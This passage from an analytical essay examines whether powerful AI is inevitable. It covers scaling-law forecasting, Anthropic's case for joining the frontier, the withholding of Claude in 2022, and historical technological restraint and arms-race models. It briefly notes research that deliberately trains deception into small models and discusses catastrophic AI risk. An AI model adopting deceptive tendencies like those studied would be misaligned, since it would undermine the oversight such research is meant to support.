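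This evidence is good but limited, and Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated it. They had measured the loss on six emergent tasks and found that it improved even while the scores were flat, but they pointed out that this smooth improvement did not let anyone predict when the scores would rise sharply. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist, made the same objection in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. Wei has also argued that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic told Quanta Magazine that some jumps remain even with continuous scores. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may have emergent abilities and that their own work explains only some of the claimed examples.

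The two sides disagree less than it seems, because a smooth score is suited to forecasting progress and a strict one to judging what a model can be trusted to do. The calculation for five digits also applies roughly to long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. A small, predictable gain in reliability could therefore turn a model that usually fails at long tasks into one that usually finishes them. Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, has to work alone for days or weeks, so it might arrive abruptly even if its underlying abilities improve smoothly.

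Another possibility is that abilities depend more on loss than on model size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that loss predicts performance, but that on some tasks performance starts to improve only once the loss falls below a certain value. A developer who knew these thresholds in advance could work out the compute needed to reach them, but in practice researchers find a threshold only after some model has crossed it. The paper also warns that its trends may not hold for larger models.

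### Predicting test scores from loss

To measure how reliably ability improves as loss falls, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed results from an earlier project that had tested models on 46 tasks. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern, or showed no trend.

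The choice of text for measuring loss could even reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a conversational question-answering test. At a given loss, the RedPajama models scored higher when loss was measured on web text, but the C4 models scored higher when it was measured on computer code. The experimental setup mattered too. Scores on a set of common-sense questions rose and fell irregularly in one project but followed a clean trend in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues relied on data from only two projects, and they think better methods may make forecasts of ability from loss more dependable.

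Loss tracks ability much more closely when developers keep the training data the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews evidence that, in that case, models with the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size, design or tokenizer. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, some on repeated text and some on paraphrases of it. On every task it tested, all the models fell on a single curve, and lower loss always meant better results. These models are tiny by current standards, and the relationship may not hold when a developer improves its training data between generations.

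Some researchers have had more success predicting test performance without relying on average loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts test accuracy directly from compute. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to make the forecast, and gives it the losses on individual tokens because averaging them discards useful information. Across 66 tasks, the network predicted 44% better than a standard curve.

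*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses measurements other than loss from early in a training run to forecast accuracy after about 18 times as much compute. It also lists cases where loss misleads, such as translation, where loss can keep falling while quality declines. An 18-fold forecast is useful to a developer deciding whether to continue a run, but it covers a much smaller increase in compute than OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, which covered a factor of 1,000. As of 2026, researchers can predict average scores fairly well for models built in the same way, but their forecasts are still often wrong for a particular task or a model built in a new way.

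Training after pretraining makes forecasting even harder. In 2023 OpenAI found that GPT-4 scored about the same on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this training, so its exam results seemed to come from pretraining. But *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training can change a model's scores substantially without more pretraining compute. Because two developers who use the same amount of pretraining compute may get very different results, the paper estimates the highest score that models can reach with a given amount.

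## Anthropic and the case for a safety-minded developer, 2021 to 2023

Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-3 with 50 to 60% of the company's compute. But he did not decide when OpenAI released its models, whom it hired or how it presented itself to the public. He told Big Technology (2025) that these "are not things that you control just by training the models." He and a close group of colleagues disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to make these decisions. Jack Clark, one of the group, recalls that they spent half their time trying to convince other people and the other half working. In December 2020 Amodei, his sister Daniela, Clark and several others left, and early in 2021 they founded Anthropic.

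Scaling laws were part of the reason. Clark says that Amodei looked at the technology and assumed it would work, and that anyone who expects a machine to become as smart as a person has to worry about safety. In *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, Amodei says that AI is "built from simple components" and that anyone with enough money can build it.

The founders had other reasons too. Ben Mann, another co-founder, says in the interview *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025) that they felt safety wasn't OpenAI's top priority. Someone who spoke to Amodei at the time told Perrigo that Amodei distrusted Altman and Brockman. An article in To Vima also cites disputes over power and credit. People who want to run their own laboratory have an interest in believing the participation argument, though none of this makes it unsound.

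The new company, which had fewer than two dozen employees, planned to build leading language models, adopt safe practices that would put pressure on other developers, and publish what it learned except for the core technical details. Clark remembers "how inevitable so much of it felt to people on the inside". He meant that scaling laws had shown them a path to good models. His remark covers the first two steps of the argument from inevitability, but not the claim that someone else would build such models if Anthropic didn't.

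### What Anthropic inferred from the curves

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) argued that more computation makes AI more capable in general, and that the computation used for the largest models was growing exponentially. In 2019 the company's future founders had thought that several "walls" might stop this progress, including logical reasoning, long-term memory and the handling of images as well as text. Some had since been overcome. Training a model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers could spend much more.

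According to a footnote, GPT-3 used about 250 times as much compute as GPT-2, and Anthropic guessed that the best models of 2023 used about 50 times as much as GPT-3. It expected another thousandfold increase over the next five years. By the compute law of 2020, a 250-fold increase lowers the loss by 24% and a thousandfold increase lowers it by 29%. To forecast what a model with lower loss could do, Anthropic relied on what it called informed intuition. Many of its staff felt that a thousandfold increase in compute could produce human-level performance at most tasks. The company concluded only that the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade was greater than 10%.

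That is a good reason to prepare for powerful AI, but it is much weaker than the claim that powerful AI will come regardless. Anthropic also offered almost no argument that other developers would replace it if it stayed out. It wrote that it might prefer the transition to take centuries, but had to prepare for what it expected. Anthropic was treating the pace of AI as something to forecast, although it was about to become one of the companies setting that pace.

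Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. In that case, it would gather evidence and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous systems. This plan makes sense only if some achievable coalition could prevent or at least delay such systems, so Anthropic was not relying on the coalition reading of inevitability in 2023.

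### The argument at its strongest

Anthropic condensed the participation argument into one sentence in Claude's constitution, published on 21 January 2026. The company bets that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to less careful developers.

A strong version of the argument starts from the premise that several companies are close to the frontier and have the money and methods to continue. If a careful company stays away, the others will continue at nearly the same speed, and the one least concerned about safety may end up with the best models. If the careful company joins, it can study dangerous abilities as they appear and show that precautions are compatible with commercial success. Every other developer can then adopt those precautions, so even a company with a small market share can make the whole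 industry safer. The company can justify joining if it expects to remove more risk than it adds, even if it isn't certain, and it can still stop if it finds evidence that it was wrong.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it, rather than being a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of the dice. He founded Anthropic on the theory that its existence could lower the total risk, and he writes that the company would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

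In its constitution, Anthropic takes full responsibility for its actions rather than using competition or inevitability as an excuse. It also says that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI quite differently, with more caution and less commercial pressure. Taking part is therefore a second-best choice, and is harder to defend if the company's presence makes better coordination less likely.

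### Safety research that needs large models

Anthropic gave several reasons for doing safety research at the frontier. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of written principles. Small models do this badly. Researchers also have to find out whether a method that works today will still work on a larger model. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably have to come from studying them.

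Much of this work requires access to the model itself, because researchers cannot retrain another company's model or examine its internal workings just by sending it questions.

Some evidence suggests that this access is useful. In May 2024 Anthropic announced that its researchers had found millions of "features" inside a version of Claude, each a combination of artificial neurons that represents a concept. The researchers could change the model's behaviour by turning features on and off. Perrigo describes the work as a major breakthrough towards checking whether a model has hidden dangerous abilities.

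But Anthropic's account shows that some important work did not need frontier models. Its researchers found understandable circuits in image-recognition models before the company existed, and later in small language models. The company also planned to deliberately train harmful tendencies such as deception into small models, because small models can do less damage.

Even when research needs the largest models, the researchers may not have to work for a company that sells those models. By November 2026 Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. This weakens the case for founding another developer. But outsiders can do such work only if a developer gives them access or a government forces it to, and a careful developer may be more willing to be the first to do so.

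### How a race to the top is supposed to work

Amodei describes the race to the top as a market mechanism. Many recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He says the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and competitors can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

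The best-known example is the responsible scaling policy, which Anthropic introduced in September 2023. The company pledged not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safety measures. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, and by mid-2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar ones.

The order of events fits Amodei's account but doesn't prove it. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that large laboratories under similar regulatory pressure may have developed similar policies independently. Better evidence would be competitors adopting a burdensome practice soon after Anthropic did, when no government was asking for it. Amodei's story about recruits comes closer, because it describes how the influence spreads. The story is plausible in an industry that competes fiercely for researchers, but Amodei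 has the most interest in its being true.

A company can also appear to adopt a safety practice without following it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how easily a company could signal good intentions without acting on them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studies "costly signals", which are promises or actions where the sender loses something if it backs down. A scaling policy is a costly signal only if breaking or weakening it would hurt the company. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, told Perrigo that these voluntary processes "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". He welcomed the policies but wanted governments to set the thresholds.

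Anthropic's incentives are a more basic difficulty. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, criticises *Core Views* for ignoring the strong reasons that founders, funders and employees would all have to accelerate. He also asks why other laboratories would take notice of Anthropic's safety work. Amodei's account of recruitment partly answers that question, but the problem of incentives has become more serious as costs have risen. In 2024 Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3 at between $30 million and $300 million, and expected frontier models to cost about $1 billion that year. If the trend continued, the generation after that would cost about $10 billion.

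Anthropic tried to protect itself through its legal structure. It is a public benefit corporation, and a trust whose members own no shares elects some of its directors. This gives the company more freedom to turn down money, but it still needs to raise it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and an early investor, told Big Technology that Amodei had promised to run a very small company and that it was now a large, normal one.

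OpenAI can also influence Anthropic. When Big Technology asked OpenAI about Amodei's criticisms, a spokesperson replied that OpenAI's decisions on partnerships, releases and funding had become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic".

### Influence on law and on who builds AI

Anthropic also hopes to improve the law. Its constitution says that commercial success gives it more influence on policy and industry norms. A company that trains frontier models can give lawmakers evidence about them and show that a proposed rule is practical by following it first. In July 2023 Amodei told senators that AI capable of "large-scale destruction" could exist as soon as 2025. By 2024 he and Clark had close ties with officials and lawmakers in Washington.

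It isn't clear how much of that attention Anthropic earned by building models. Perrigo credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to the dangers Amodei had worried about for years. Anthropic's influence also did not always favour caution. Clark urged the American government to invest in computing infrastructure and not to underestimate China, and Amodei said the United States had to stay ahead while providing reasonable safeguards. Such policies may help democracies keep their lead, but they can also speed up AI.

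A company with products to sell is also easy to distrust. Critics have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect large companies from competition, which Amodei denies. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it". Amodei called this an outrageous lie. The dispute was still going in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). An investor claimed to have heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company, and Amodei published a long defence of the company's approach to regulation and the way it talks about risk.

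In *Anthropic Against Itself*, Leicht argues that if a company wants a particular law and also publishes alarming findings about its models, opponents of the law will discount the findings even if they are accurate. This could weaken the alarm that Anthropic planned to sound in its pessimistic scenario, where other people would most need to believe it.

The last claimed benefit is that a careful company gives careful people somewhere to work. The founding team is an example. DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal* reports that Anthropic's staff appeared to support Amodei's cause when rivals were making large offers in 2025. A loyal staff gives the company some protection against its investors, since the company could not easily replace researchers who objected to a decision.

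But the people who joined Anthropic would otherwise have worked somewhere else. Those who came from OpenAI left it with fewer cautious employees, which may have made it less careful. Clark recalls spending half his time there on arguments, which suggests that the cautious employees had little influence, so the loss may have been small. The other drawback is that careful researchers at a frontier company also help make its models more powerful.

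### Weighing the benefit against the acceleration

Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, because it can pull the others along with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that the approach still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully.

A simple rule can show what is at stake. Let b be the risk of catastrophe that the company's presence removes, in percentage points. Let m be the number of months by which it brings powerful AI forward, and r the risk that each of those months adds by leaving everyone less time to prepare. Joining then reduces the total risk if

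b > m × r

Suppose b is 2 percentage points and r is 0.3. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Months of acceleration (m) | Risk removed (b) | Risk added (m × r) | Effect of joining on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 points lower |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 points lower |
| 8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 points higher |

The break-even point is just under seven months of acceleration. The company should join if the acceleration is less than that and otherwise stay out.

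On the strongest reading of "regardless", the date on which powerful AI arrives is fixed, so a new competitor can't speed up the others and m is zero. This removes the main drawback of joining, and even a tiny reduction in risk is enough to justify it. But b still has to be above zero, so the argument works best if a developer can change how carefully its rivals build AI but not how fast.

That combination is hard to believe, because competitors respond to each other's products as well as safety practices. According to a June 2026 Reuters report republished by Inside Retail, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models in late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. OpenAI later put more resources into its coding product after Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code. If rivals would build powerful AI "nearly as fast" without Anthropic, as Amodei has claimed, then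 m is small but not zero.

The rule can also compare ways of joining the frontier. Suppose a company that stays slightly behind the leader removes 1.5 points of risk and accelerates development by two months, while a leading company removes 2.5 points and accelerates it by seven. With r still at 0.3, following lowers total risk by 0.9 points and leading lowers it by only 0.4. The leader's greater influence on safety is outweighed by the extra acceleration in this example, so an argument for joining the frontier does not necessarily justify leading it.

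Even the assumption that b is positive needs checking. Anthropic described three possible worlds: an optimistic one where existing safety methods are nearly enough, an intermediate one where safety is hard but achievable, and a pessimistic one where it is practically impossible. It expected its work to matter most in the intermediate world. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the three worlds have probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, and that the company removes no risk in the first and 5 points in the second. In the third, suppose it adds 2.5 points, because methods that seem to work lead people to build systems they would otherwise have refused to. On average, the company would remove 2 points of risk. If it added 12.5 points in the pessimistic world instead, the average would be zero.

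This danger is realistic, because Anthropic warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. But if the company discovered the problem in time and people believed its warning, it could do more good in the pessimistic world than in any other. Whether b is positive or negative depends on how well developers can tell these worlds apart, which Anthropic's research is partly meant to find out.

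The same work can also produce both benefit and acceleration. Amodei helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anthropic counts it as safety research because it makes models more helpful and honest, but admits it also has economic value. The friendly personality that won Claude good reviews in 2023 also came partly from safety work. Better safety methods can therefore bring in customers and investment, which increase m.

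The value of r is no more certain. An extra month for safety research may be worth little if researchers don't yet have the models they need to study, and a great deal when powerful AI is close. Its value could be negative if the delay allowed a more dangerous developer to catch up. The rule also leaves out the good that earlier AI might do. Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness that was then fatal in about half of cases, and within four years a new treatment could cure 95%. Someone who gives weight to losses like this will accept more acceleration than the rule allows. And the rule is applied to one company at a time, so several developers might each use it to justify joining and together cause far more acceleration than any of them counted.

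### Holding back Claude in 2022

Anthropic had to decide within two years of its founding whether to risk accelerating AI development. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, according to *Core Views*, although Perrigo dates the end of training to the summer. The company then had about 50 employees, and releasing the chatbot could have made it famous. Amodei decided to keep Claude for internal safety research. In a 2026 podcast reported by NDTV, he said Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely.

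Anthropic treated speeding up AI development as a harm, which a company that believed the timing was fixed would have had no reason to do. To avoid causing it, Anthropic gave up probably billions of dollars, by Perrigo's estimate. For the same reason, it generally doesn't publish research on making models more capable.

Holding Claude back did not prevent a race to release chatbots. Roose (2023), in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, reported that in mid-November 2022 OpenAI's staff unexpectedly received orders to release a chatbot within two weeks. OpenAI had been planning to release GPT-4 and some chatbots early in 2023. The Reuters report in Inside Retail, citing four people familiar with the matter, said OpenAI changed its plans after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product. ChatGPT came out on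 30 November 2022, three to four months before the March 2023 launch OpenAI had at one point considered.

This episode supports both sides. OpenAI had similar projects and would probably have released a chatbot within months whatever Anthropic did, which fits the single-actor reading. But if the Reuters account is right, Anthropic hurried OpenAI without releasing anything, because OpenAI's leaders feared the product it had. Holding back releases can reduce m, but it can't remove the effect a developer has on its rivals by being a credible competitor.

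The three or four months concern the launch of a product, so they don't measure m. GPT-4 was nearly ready by then, and research would have continued without ChatGPT. The early launch could have brought powerful AI forward by much less than three months if money and talent were coming soon anyway, or by more if the excitement prompted investments that would otherwise have come much later. It also gave regulators an earlier warning.

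Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that he suspected Anthropic was right to hold Claude back, but it was "not totally clear-cut". Anthropic had begun to release Claude by March 2023, after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A year later it released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable publicly available model. By 2026 the head of Arena, a company that compares AI models, expected every release from Anthropic to bring one from OpenAI soon afterwards, and vice versa.

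## Objections to the premise and to the inference, 2022 to 2025

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She asked why so few of the people who feared AI had tried to delay it, and she saw a double standard in how they judged ambition. People around her had spent about fifteen years trying to work out how to make a superintelligent machine safe, but they thought it absurdly ambitious to persuade others not to build one. Grace wasn't sure that any particular attempt to slow AI was a good idea, but she objected that people had dismissed all such attempts with little thought, partly because they assumed that nobody can change the path technology follows.

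### Technologies that people left alone

Grace points out that most possible machines never get built. Companies don't need a treaty to stop them from making a product that would ruin them. If superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, including its developers, then they have no underlying economic incentive to build it and would do so only by mistake. That exception is a large one, however, because developers may well misjudge the danger.

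She also lists about ten valuable fields that she thinks concern about safety or ethics has slowed drastically, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and much of medical research. Progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. The example counts against the claim that a technology will arrive "nearly as fast", but not against the claim that it will arrive eventually, since penicillin did.

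Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives a longer list that includes many weapons. States gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had considered or begun. The physicist Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because abandoned projects get little attention and historians tend to assume in hindsight that they would never have worked. Some probably wouldn't have, and Maas admits that the motives for restraint are often hard to determine.

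The 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research shows how much the circumstances of restraint matter. A group of leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined genes from different species, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, scientists replaced the halt with guidelines that still ruled out the riskiest experiments. The rules loosened as the feared accidents failed to happen, and by 1982 patients could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria. Restraint changed how the technology arrived and delayed parts of it slightly. Like AI, the technology turned out to have great commercial value, but in 1974 hardly any company had invested in it. The scientists asking for a pause were also the ones doing the experiments, and no military was pressing them to continue.

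Human reproductive cloning has stayed off the market for much longer. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and many countries then banned cloning people. Nearly thirty years later, nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. Grace finds cloning and the genetic modification of humans especially telling, because countries have held back without an explicit agreement, although she thinks both could make a country more competitive. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin babies, a Chinese court sent him to prison. But anyone who breaks a cloning ban must wait about twenty years for the clone to grow up. Cloning also has a small market and little military value, whereas AI earns money within months of its release and armies already buy it.

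Restraint failed with biological weapons. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, and a convention banning the development and stockpiling of such weapons came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union signed the convention, which had no system of inspections, and then secretly expanded its own programme, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. Biological weapons have no commercial value, and their military value is doubtful because they are hard to aim and may infect the side that uses them. If a government would cheat for so little, the temptation to cheat on an AI treaty could be much stronger.

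AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* looked for cases where more was at stake. Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth might prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion of climate damage a year for a thousandth of that amount, but scientists and activists have stopped even small experiments. Deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month. The researchers' most serious doubt is whether anyone could have profited, since nobody can charge the world for a cooler climate. An AI developer, by contrast, can charge its customers. These cases therefore show that societies will give up enormous benefits, but they are weaker evidence that companies will give up enormous profits.

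Nuclear power is a closer match, because replacing coal with it could save American utilities and their customers tens of billions of dollars a year. American safety rules raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. They also slowed learning, because engineers who built fewer plants had fewer chances to find savings. Until around 1970, each doubling of total nuclear capacity had cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction, a power law much like the scaling laws for loss. Restricting AI products might slow AI in a similar way by cutting the revenue that pays for the next training run. But developers can make much of their progress in the laboratory, and AI Impacts is very unsure how much restrictions on use would hold back dangerous systems.

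Restraint can also be a mistake. From the 1970s to the 2000s, according to Grace, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year.

Maas himself warns against optimism about AI. Governments found it easiest to abandon technologies that were expected to be useful only at the end of a long programme, that a single institution controlled, or that the public disliked. AI has many developers and profitable uses at every stage of development. The history of restraint disproves the claim that people always build what is valuable, but it gives much less reason to expect them to hold back from AI.

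### When racing makes sense

Another reason for thinking AI inevitable is that its developers are in an arms race, in which each must build because the others might. Grace tests this idea with a simple game. Two players each have ten units of wealth and can either build or pass. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. She then adds a chance that building by either player destroys everything both of them own. Compared with a result of zero if both pass, one player's average result is:

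| Chance of destruction | Builds alone | Both build | Only the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | −1 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 |

Building is always better when there is no danger, which is the classic arms race, and never better when destruction is certain. When the chance of destruction is 50%, each player should copy the other. If the rival builds, building loses six units while passing loses ten. If the rival passes, passing is better. Two players who trust each other can therefore both pass, and neither has a reason to cheat.

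If p is the chance of destruction, building alone is worth 9 − 20p, which is positive only when p is below 45%. Once the rival is building, joining in is better until p reaches 90%. Grace notes that the loss from destruction should be far more than ten times the research cost. If that loss is 100 units, building alone is worthwhile only when p is below about 8%, but the 90% figure doesn't change, because the game assumes that a second builder adds no danger. A player facing a determined rival therefore takes on no extra risk by joining, which is also the reasoning behind the inevitability premise. If the second builder does add danger, perhaps by making both sides hurry, joining can become the worse choice. With p at 10%, it stops being worthwhile once it raises the chance of destruction by more than eight percentage points.

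In a more elaborate model, Grace lets players divide their effort between speed and safety, and half of each player's safety work also protects the other. She tries a case that seems to favour racing, in which the danger is modest and the rival has slightly worse intentions and puts all its effort into speed. The best choice is still to work only on safety and let the rival win, because it is better for the rival to win with half the necessary precautions than for the player to win with none. Grace has little confidence in her models and claims only that they are better than the intuition in favour of racing. Anthropic would answer that some safety research needs frontier models, and that rivals copy competitors more readily than bystanders. If so, a developer that leaves the race also loses some of its ability to make the winner safer.

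### A later date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, is more pessimistic than Grace about both AI and what delay can achieve. In a passage she quotes, he predicts that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so. He argues that even if all the powerful developers held back together, they would only postpone the danger, unless hardware and software stopped improving everywhere.

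Grace replies that postponing powerful AI could be worth a lot. She suspects that people treat any nonzero force as unlimited, and so count a temporary delay as no delay at all. An extra year gives eight billion people more time, and some of them might do something useful with it. Relations between governments can change within a year, and public opinion can change much faster, as it did when covid spread in February 2020. She also doubts that a year or two is the longest delay possible, since regulation has often held technologies back for much longer.

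This objection accepts that powerful AI will arrive and rejects only the fixed-course reading, that nobody can change when or how.

A defender of speed can reply that a delay is more useful later, because researchers may learn more about safety from advanced models than from primitive ones. On this view, a field that can delay only for a limited time should wait until the models are almost dangerous. Grace accepts that this may be right. But the plan requires developers to recognise when models have reached that point and then stop when the commercial rewards are greatest, and each year of racing beforehand makes that harder.

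### One or two months each

If six developers each bring powerful AI forward by only one or two months, together they may bring it forward by most of a year.

Even if each developer joins only when it expects to remove more risk than it adds, the developers together can still increase risk. Suppose six developers each speed up AI by 1.5 months, each month adds 0.3 percentage points of risk, and a developer removes one point if it is the only careful one. Each expects to remove one point and add 0.45, so each joins. Together they speed up AI by nine months and add 2.7 points. If they publish similar policies and discover similar safety methods, they won't remove six points between them. If they remove only two, risk rises by 0.7 points. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but the error is a common kind of double counting. A developer can avoid it by asking how much risk it would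 remove beyond what the careful developers already there remove.

Calculating the payoffs correctly doesn't always prevent a bad outcome. In Grace's game with a 50% chance of destruction, each player is right to build once the other is building, but both end up six units worse off than if neither had built. Parfit argued more generally that each member of a group can make the best choice available even when the group as a whole should have acted differently.

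The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* in late 2025, before starting work on Claude's character. In it, he considers the idea that Anthropic should follow whatever policy it would want every developer to follow, which would presumably mean not racing. He replies that some developers say they will charge ahead whatever anyone else does. Anthropic's restraint can't bring about a general policy of restraint if some of the others would never adopt it.

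In the example, suppose two of the six developers are this determined and the other four withdraw. Their withdrawal gives back six months, which lowers risk by 1.8 points, but removes up to two points of protection, so the choice is nearly even. Carlsmith's reply is therefore a fair defence against the demand that one company, or a few, should stop alone. It does not answer the case for enforceable limits, which he supports and which would also bind the two determined developers. Any developer could also make the same reply by pointing to a dangerous rival, as OpenAI's founders pointed to DeepMind.

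### What happens when people say it is inevitable

Some critics think that calling powerful AI inevitable helps make it so. *The AGI Mythology*, a 2025 publication by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, describes a "veneer of inevitability" around AI, the idea that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will. The institute thinks this idea helps companies raise money and gives governments an excuse to do nothing. According to Tech Policy Press's *The World Is Already Resisting AI*, the journalist Karen Hao calls such rhetoric a political choice that closes off debate and protects a few companies from having to answer for what they do.

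Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives examples. In 2024 the California legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill that September, though nobody can say how much the warning contributed. Another example is an American government plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the plan had made it harder to argue for safety rules in China.

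Google's slowness to build a rival to GPT-3 also suggests that belief in scaling affects how quickly companies develop AI. If Google moved slowly in 2020 because it doubted scaling, confident talk about scaling may have led others to move faster later.

But investors have had better evidence than talk since ChatGPT attracted millions of users. A prediction that fulfils itself is still correct, and a company deciding in 2025 whether to join in faced rivals that already had the money, whatever had persuaded the investors. The objection is more useful to governments and voters, because they could still change the conditions that made the prediction come true.

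Saying that powerful AI is coming can also lead people to regulate it, and many people who want it banned also say it is coming. AI Now isn't persuaded by this defence, arguing that warnings of extinction advertise AI as all-powerful and feed the idea of an arms race. It also doubted that AGI was close, citing a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it. Language models have since produced important new mathematics, which makes that doubt harder to maintain, but AI Now's argument about the effect of the warnings doesn't depend on whether AGI is close.

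### Who gains, and who is responsible

Many of the people who call AI inevitable would profit if others agreed. According to Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded it was just a sales pitch. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read essay calling for a trillion-dollar effort to beat China to AGI. He soon started an investment fund, now said to manage over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

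An argument can be sound even if the person making it profits from it. Self-interest is a reason to discount someone's word, but not to ignore evidence that others can check, such as measurements of how quickly rivals catch up. It matters most for claims that outsiders can't check, including a company's promise to stop if the danger became too great.

Carlsmith's views are notable because many of them are awkward for his new employer, Anthropic. He thinks that AI has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that. In his view, the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the danger, so the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else might do it instead. He adds that people who simply want to be involved can easily abuse this justification. He is also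 wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on the company doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. He admits that owning shares could affect his judgement, and plans to live so that he could afford to leave.

Even someone with no such bias might think it wrong to join an AI company. Williams's chemist could refuse a job that somebody else would fill, and Parfit held that an act can be wrong even if it changes nothing. The people AI endangers also never agreed to the risk, and Carlsmith believes that no private company should be able to impose this kind of risk on everyone alive. He asks separately whether a company does more harm than good, whether one employee's work there does good, and whether taking the job is permissible even if it does. He doesn't settle the last question with an argument, but reports a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows who work on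 safety inside AI companies are acting rightly. One reader replied that Carlsmith's post read as "a full justification for not working at Anthropic".

A better answer may be that the people at risk would prefer a careful developer to join if its presence made them safer. This could justify imposing a smaller risk in place of a larger one. But the answer works only if joining reduces the danger, so a developer that makes no difference can't claim to be protecting anyone.

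### Why safety researchers did not fight the laboratories

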